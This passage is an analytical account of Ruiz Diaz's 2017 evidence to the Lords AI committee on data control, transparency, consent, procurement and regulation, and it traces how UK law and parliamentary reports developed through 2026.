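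Ruiz Diaz saw more potential in the GDPR's accountability principle, which makes an organisation responsible for complying with data protection law and for being able to demonstrate that it does. When the chairman complained near the end of the session that nothing obliged designers to think about transparency in advance, Ruiz Diaz replied that the principle could require a good deal of it. He said an organisation could do very little under a minimal reading, but under a strong one it would explain what data it uses, where the data comes from and what it does with it, and would "lay out all your algorithms and your systems".

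The first part of the strong reading is plausible, because an organisation that cannot say where its data came from will struggle to prove that it obtained the data lawfully. The second part is more ambitious, because an organisation can demonstrate compliance to the ICO in private, and the principle does not give the public a right to see its algorithms.

In the notes he went further, suggesting that perhaps people can fully trust only open source software that outsiders can inspect. He added that some kinds of machine learning have inherent limits on transparency. Thereaux described one of those limits when he said that a neural network's weights explain nothing, which is a strong argument against treating open source as a sufficient test. Ruiz Diaz concluded that until researchers find better technical methods, people will have to take responsibility for explaining what an AI system has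 done.

In their written evidence, Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben cite the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three reasons why a system may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the observer lacks the technical skill to understand it, or the way it learns makes it hard for anyone to follow. Making the software open source removes the secrecy. It helps people without technical skill only if an expert examines the software for them, and it does little about the opacity that comes from the way the system learns.

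### The new rules on automated decisions

Parliament has since relaxed the rules on decisions that software makes alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and its three exceptions with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now make such decisions on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. For example, an employer could let software reject job applicants without asking for their consent.

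Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must also tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Open Rights Group (2024) and other organisations had urged ministers to reconsider. They wrote that students could have challenged the algorithm that assigned A-level results in 2020 under the existing law but would be unable to do so under the Bill. This overstates the Act's effect, because the Act preserves a right to contest. Their warning that people would have to prove their innocence when a machine was wrong was more accurate. The old rule required an organisation to fit within an exception before it could automate a decision, whereas the new one usually lets it go ahead and leaves the person affected to object afterwards.

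Writing for Open Rights Group in *Briefing*, Mariano delli Santi (2025) recommended extending the Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. Kaltheuner had given the peers a reason for this in 2017, arguing that if a police officer follows biased software without being able to assess it critically, the result is the same as if the computer had decided. Parliament did not adopt the extension, so the safeguards still depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, though the new articles require organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling when judging that involvement.

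### Consent and systems that do no harm

Lord Levene asked how to manage data for the public good. Ruiz Diaz said he was "very critical of the idea of consent and control", although he supported the GDPR's stricter rules on consent. He wanted organisations to build systems that "simply do not do bad things" rather than rely on people to refuse. He said an organisation that expected people to dislike some use of their data should either drop that use or build an alternative. If a public body had to go ahead in the public interest, it should explain openly who would benefit and who would lose. The chairman asked whether he meant some kind of ethical screening, and he agreed.

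His doubts about consent fit with his earlier comments on data trusts, when he asked that people know about each use of their data. People who can't refuse a use can still complain if they know about it. Thereaux had already called informed consent "a joke" in practice, since a service typically shows people 100 pages of legal text and a single box to tick.

Kaltheuner disagreed, saying that in really complex systems good intentions can still result in harm, which is why safeguards and consent matter. The risks and benefits of a well-meant project may also fall on different people. Her objection is a problem for Ruiz Diaz's proposal, because a company that screens its own system may sincerely conclude that it does nothing bad. He had partly anticipated this in his notes, where he remarked that everyone claims to be working for the public good. He called there for a detailed look at the wider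 and long-term effects of specific activities, but did not say who should carry it out. Consent doesn't solve the problem either if people cannot understand what they are agreeing to.

### An expert body instead of an AI regulator

Lord St John of Bletso asked whether AI needed its own watchdog or regulator. Ruiz Diaz said no. He wrote in his notes that the problems differ between sectors and that a new regulator would overlap with the existing ones, leaving gaps between them. He preferred that existing regulators learn about AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would need to understand how machine learning discriminates, and the Intellectual Property Office should start work on copyright and patents.

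Ruiz Diaz didn't think the ICO could do the job alone. He told the peers that its role in Hall and Pesenti's framework for explaining AI decisions was potentially problematic, because its remit is data protection, and discrimination and wider questions of privacy and fairness might fall outside that. His notes added competition and financial abuse. Data protection covers more of these issues than he implied, since fairness is one of its legal principles and the ICO can act on discriminatory uses of personal data. But he was right that the ICO has no general power over discrimination or competition.

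Ruiz Diaz proposed a trusted independent body of experts to support the regulators. In the session he said it could give advice, issue opinions and recommendations, and potentially help individuals who had a complaint or query about a system. In the notes he gave it a stronger role, in which it would also investigate at the public's request. Failure to get enough information should trigger a formal investigation under the relevant law, such as privacy, discrimination or finance law.

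The version in the notes is close to the watchdog that Lord St John had asked about. It could not fine anyone, and apparently could not demand documents, but refusing to cooperate would have consequences. The peers heard only the weaker version, in which a company could ignore the body without much risk. Lord St John asked whether a watchdog would struggle to find qualified staff. Ruiz Diaz agreed that skills were in short supply but did not see this as a limitation, since training could be part of the plan.

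### Manipulation and delegated decisions

Lord Puttnam asked how to avoid reinforcing unintended prejudices, and what Parliament could do to strengthen democracy. Ruiz Diaz made one point about prejudice in his notes, which was that people cannot avoid making human choices by using AI to fix social problems. Even without bias, he wrote, "we may disagree with a computer decision". For instance, a council's software could rank families for housing without error or prejudice, and residents might still disagree with its priorities, which better data would not resolve.

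He similarly told the peers that society could not delegate all its responsibility for decisions to computer systems or expect them to be fair. As a practical way to apply this, Thereaux suggested that AI could inform decisions that significantly affected someone's life, but a person who understood how it had been trained would be responsible for the outcome and able to overrule the AI.

Ruiz Diaz then raised a problem that neither human review nor individual rights would solve. He said that much of data protection law assumes a person with free will who can make independent choices, but that companies were combining AI with behavioural economics and manipulation techniques. He feared "systemic manipulation of society" that would call free will and democracy into question. If a system can influence what people want, their consent is poor evidence that they have not been harmed, and no single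 person may have suffered enough to complain. He offered no evidence that such manipulation was already working on that scale, and no remedy beyond "eternal vigilance" and more systematic public education. He told Lord Puttnam that there were no simple solutions.

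## The committee's report and what followed, April 2018 to December 2026

The committee's report, published on 16 April 2018, names Ruiz Diaz in footnote 69, on data ownership, and in the list of witnesses. The peers also agreed with much of what he had said about data trusts and the value of public data, but their footnotes on those subjects cite other people. This agreement is weak evidence that he influenced them, because they also had many written submissions, some of which made the same complaints in more detail than he had time for.

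### From data ownership to data control

In paragraph 62 of its report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said its members had first thought in terms of data ownership, but experts had persuaded them that data control was a better concept. In footnote 69 the committee cited all six witnesses from the two panels of 31 October and credited Ruiz Diaz with the *Datateam* precedent. It described the ruling as a finding that databases are not tangible property that anyone can possess, which is narrower and more accurate than what he had told them. In the main text it quoted Thereaux, whose example of the phone call explains the difficulty better than a dispute about a lien.

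Ruiz Diaz therefore contributed to the report's change of vocabulary. But the peers gave personal control a large role, even though he had told them he was very critical of "consent and control". They thought greater individual control was the best answer to people's concerns about how companies use their data. They also wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the Government was setting up, to study Open Banking, which lets customers have their bank share their records with other firms. The centre would then look for similar arrangements outside finance.

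### Representation in data trusts

The peers objected that people whose data was in a data trust would have no way to make their views heard. They recommended regular consultation, "personal data representatives" or some other form of representation. Ruiz Diaz had made a similar complaint in his notes, that citizens had no voice, but he did not raise it in the session. The peers' more likely sources are the submissions they cited from University College London and two other contributors, who had written about trusts that individuals could join and help to govern.

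The peers seem to have confused the two kinds of trust. They quoted Hall and Pesenti's statement that a data trust would not be a legal entity or institution, then in the next paragraph attributed the co-operative model from the written evidence to Hall and Pesenti. The confusion matters because a set of standard contract terms, unlike an institution, has no board to which members can elect representatives.

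The Open Data Institute tested data trusts for the Government in the winter of 2018–19, with pilots on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. By then the institute defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. Two of the three pilots dealt mainly with data about things other than people, so they could not show how patients might be represented in a trust that held hospital scans. Parliament never gave data trusts a statutory basis.

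### The value of public data

Ruiz Diaz had told Lord Hollick that public bodies did not understand what their data was worth. The peers agreed, and recommended guidance to help them estimate its value and negotiate fair agreements, perhaps using earlier deals as precedents. They also wanted the ICO to help write the guidance and to have powers to review the terms of significant data supply agreements, although Ruiz Diaz had warned them that the ICO was not set up to defend the public sector's financial interest.

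There was a practical case for choosing the ICO, because it had just investigated the Royal Free and would often be looking at large transfers of personal data anyway. But a regulator that had helped a hospital get a better price might later have to rule the same transfer unlawful. Parliament did not create the power. The Data Protection Act 2018, which became law five weeks after the report, lets the ICO check whether an organisation complies with data protection law, but not whether it made a good bargain.

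In their chapter on health, the peers noted that NHS trusts were making piecemeal arrangements with companies that might have far more experienced negotiators. They quoted the think tank Doteveryone, which said, much as Ruiz Diaz had, that the Royal Free case showed a lack of competence in negotiating with the private sector and that valuable public data had been given away.

Other witnesses were more specific than Ruiz Diaz about what the NHS should get in return for patient data. One possibility was free or favourable access to any product a company developed from the data. David Barber, a machine learning researcher, suggested a "golden share", through which companies would pay money back to those who contributed the data. DeepMind accepted that the NHS should receive something, and had given the Royal Free five years' free use of Streams in exchange for testing it. None of these options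 settles who owns the results. After five years of free use, a hospital may have to pay for a product it helped to create. The peers did not mention exclusive ownership, Ruiz Diaz's main objection, in their discussion of compensation.

The evidence on value also complicates his claim that the NHS was in a stronger position than it realised. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and AI researcher, noted that IBM had paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare and gained the records of five to six million patients. That is roughly $170 to $200 per patient, but IBM was buying a business as well as records. Harvey also called medical data "very chaotic at source", and Julian Huppert, who chaired DeepMind Health's independent review panel, said NHS data was in silos. A company that pays to clean and link such records has a reasonable claim to some of the money later made from them.

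The committee asked for a national framework on sharing NHS data by the end of 2018. The Department of Health and Social Care published guiding principles in July 2019. Under these, NHS organisations should not sign exclusive arrangements for raw data or accept conditions that stop benefits from being applied nationally. The second rule comes close to Ruiz Diaz's concern about Developed IP. A trust would breach it by signing away an improved kidney algorithm on terms that kept it from other hospitals. The principles still allow a company to own the algorithm and charge for it.

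### Explanation before openness

The peers distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system is built, from explainability, which means a system can give the information and logic behind a decision. They thought explainability would usually be more useful to the public. Source code may not show why a system reached a particular decision, because the decision also depends on the data. Ruiz Diaz had put more weight on openness.

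In another respect the peers went further than Ruiz Diaz. He had suggested that some uses of AI should not go ahead, and they proposed a test for identifying such uses. They wrote that it was not acceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until researchers found a way to explain the networks' decisions.

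Some witnesses disagreed with such a strict standard, arguing that human decisions can be impenetrable too and that using only techniques people fully understand would limit what AI could achieve. The test also depends on who decides whether an explanation is satisfactory, since a system could give a plausible account that does not match how it reached its decision. The peers left the details to guidance from expert bodies.

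The committee was less demanding about telling people that an organisation is using AI at all. It wanted industry to set up a voluntary scheme, although it described AdChoices, a similar scheme for online advertising, as largely ineffective. Ruiz Diaz had relied on a legal duty, the GDPR's accountability principle. The committee also made recommendations on two other subjects he had raised. It said that the ethical use of technology should become part of the school curriculum, and that the Government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, should commission research into the use of AI to mislead or distort public opinion.

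### Procurement for growth, then for public benefit

The peers shared the premise of Ruiz Diaz's one recommendation, writing that the £45 billion a year the Government spent on goods and services gave it "immense power" to change how its suppliers behaved. But they mainly wanted to use that power to help the AI industry grow. They recommended changing the procurement rules to give UK-based AI companies the greatest opportunity to compete, making small speculative investments in prototypes, and advertising public sector problems on an online bulletin board. Much of the evidence they cited was about efficiency and growth, such as the trade body techUK's estimate that virtual agents could save the public sector £4 billion a year.

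The committee's safeguard was to end one recommendation by saying that the procurement of UK systems should be "done in an ethical manner", a phrase it did not define. A preference for UK companies would not have prevented the contracts Ruiz Diaz complained about either, because DeepMind was based in London.

Later guidance was closer to what Ruiz Diaz wanted. In June 2020 the Office for AI, a government unit, published *Guidelines for AI procurement*, developed with the World Economic Forum. The guidelines advise buyers to assess their data before they start, explain to bidders that public benefit is a main driver of the decision, and avoid both opaque algorithms and dependence on a single supplier. A council that followed this advice would have to think about most of the issues he had raised, but the guidelines are not law and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

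The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies to have regard to the importance of maximising public benefit when they buy anything, including AI. They must consider public benefit but need not achieve it, and the duty does not mention individual rights. The Act also covers only contracts "for pecuniary interest". A hospital that supplies records in return for software might argue that it has bought nothing, so some of the earlier doubt about whether procurement rules suit such deals remains.

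### Regulators and data monopolies, 2018 to 2023

The peers concluded that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage and that existing regulators, given adequate resources and powers, were best placed to deal with AI in their sectors. Ruiz Diaz had taken this position, but so had the other witnesses on his panel. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation somewhat resembled the expert body he proposed, but it originated in the 2017 Conservative manifesto and never gained the investigative role he described in his notes. In 2024 the Government renamed it and kept it as a unit inside a department.

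The peers urged the Government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review the potential monopolisation of data by big technology companies. They did not cite Ruiz Diaz, who had said little about competition. One argument they heard against acting was a version of Thereaux's argument against ownership. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that data monopolies do not exist because a customer who gives data to one company can give it to another. That is true of a single customer's details but much less true of a whole collection, because a small company cannot ask several million people to hand over their search histories again.

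The Government's reply in June 2018 was broadly supportive and relied heavily on bodies it had already announced, including the new centre and the Office for AI. The Lords debated the report on 19 November, but such debates do not bind ministers. In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, in which it asked the ICO to develop a training course on data and AI for staff at other regulators. Ruiz Diaz had suggested in 2017 that training could address the skills shortage. In a 2023 white paper, the Government again left AI to the existing regulators.

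### Ruiz Diaz's evidence of October 2025

Ruiz Diaz gave evidence to Parliament again on 29 October 2025, this time for Amnesty International UK. He appeared alongside witnesses from Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that works on technology and discrimination against Black women. A vote in the Lords interrupted this session too. The uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), records Amnesty's position as well as his own, so differences from his 2017 evidence do not necessarily mean that he had changed his mind.

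He was firmer about what should not happen. He had not answered the question on facial recognition in 2017, but he now told the committee that mass facial recognition was "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights. He asked for clear red lines, possibly covering social scoring as well, and worried that the UK would become a dumping ground for technologies that neighbouring countries had banned.

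Ruiz Diaz's new argument was that officials treat AI systems' statistical estimates as certain, and that people lose benefits or are stopped in the street as a result. These systems will wrongly identify some people, and adjusting them to reduce one kind of mistake tends to increase another. If the police require a closer match before they stop someone, they will stop fewer innocent people but miss more of those they are looking for. Kaltheuner had made a similar point in 2017, that AI produces probabilistic results.

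He had also lost confidence in data protection law. In 2017 he thought the accountability principle could require a good deal of transparency. Eight years later he said the protections on data, access and transparency "do not seem to work at all", and that it was practically impossible for people to find out in detail how an organisation was processing their data. He wanted specific new rights to information about decisions, and warned against using a human as a rubber stamp.

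He was now undecided about a single AI regulator. He remembered an earlier inquiry, which he did not name, where many people in civil society had preferred to make the existing regulators do their job properly. He said he was "not 100% sure" of Amnesty's position, and that a new regulator would need huge resources and clear guidelines. He pointed to Ofcom, which has to make difficult judgements about free expression under the Online Safety Act, and to the regulation of water companies, which he considered a failure. Both examples involve existing regulators, so they count against his 2017 answer at least as much as against a new body.

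When a member asked for his top recommendations, Ruiz Diaz did not mention procurement. He did say that anyone deploying AI in the public sector should ask what it replaces, what it costs and whether the organisation or the public benefits, and a buyer could put those questions to a supplier before signing. He also returned to intellectual property, saying he wanted to tackle commercial confidentiality and complaining that the UK was signing trade agreements that ban access to source code. Such agreements could hinder the software inspections he had suggested in his 2017 notes.

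### The human rights report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026, after ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for an AI Bill with obligations that increase with the risk a system poses. The committee wanted to ban some uses outright, with a public consultation on the details, and suggested subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as candidates. It also wrote that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. Ruiz Diaz had argued for red lines and against rubber stamps, though other witnesses had also asked for red lines. The reference to subliminal techniques recalls his fear in 2017 that companies would use AI to manipulate people.

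The committee recommended a single independent regulator, established by statute, that would take complaints, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. This departed clearly from the Lords report of 2018 and from Ruiz Diaz's hesitation about a regulator. The members reasoned that many regulators deal with some of the harms but nobody coordinates them, so people fall into the gaps. Ruiz Diaz had also predicted gaps in 2017, but he expected a new regulator to cause them.

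In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Ruiz Diaz had described the same imbalance between DeepMind and NHS trusts, although he was concerned with who would own the results rather than who would pay for the damage. He had hoped that public bodies would negotiate better contracts, while the committee wanted developers to have legal duties regardless of what a hospital had signed.

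The Government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. It had still not appeared on 17 November, when ten organisations and experts complained in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Three of the four groups from the October 2025 panel signed the letter, but Amnesty did not. Open Rights Group signed it and published the text on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories asked for an AI Bill guaranteeing an independent regulatory body with enough power and resources to hold organisations to account. In 2017 Ruiz Diaz had told the Lords, on Open Rights Group's behalf, that AI did not need its own regulator.
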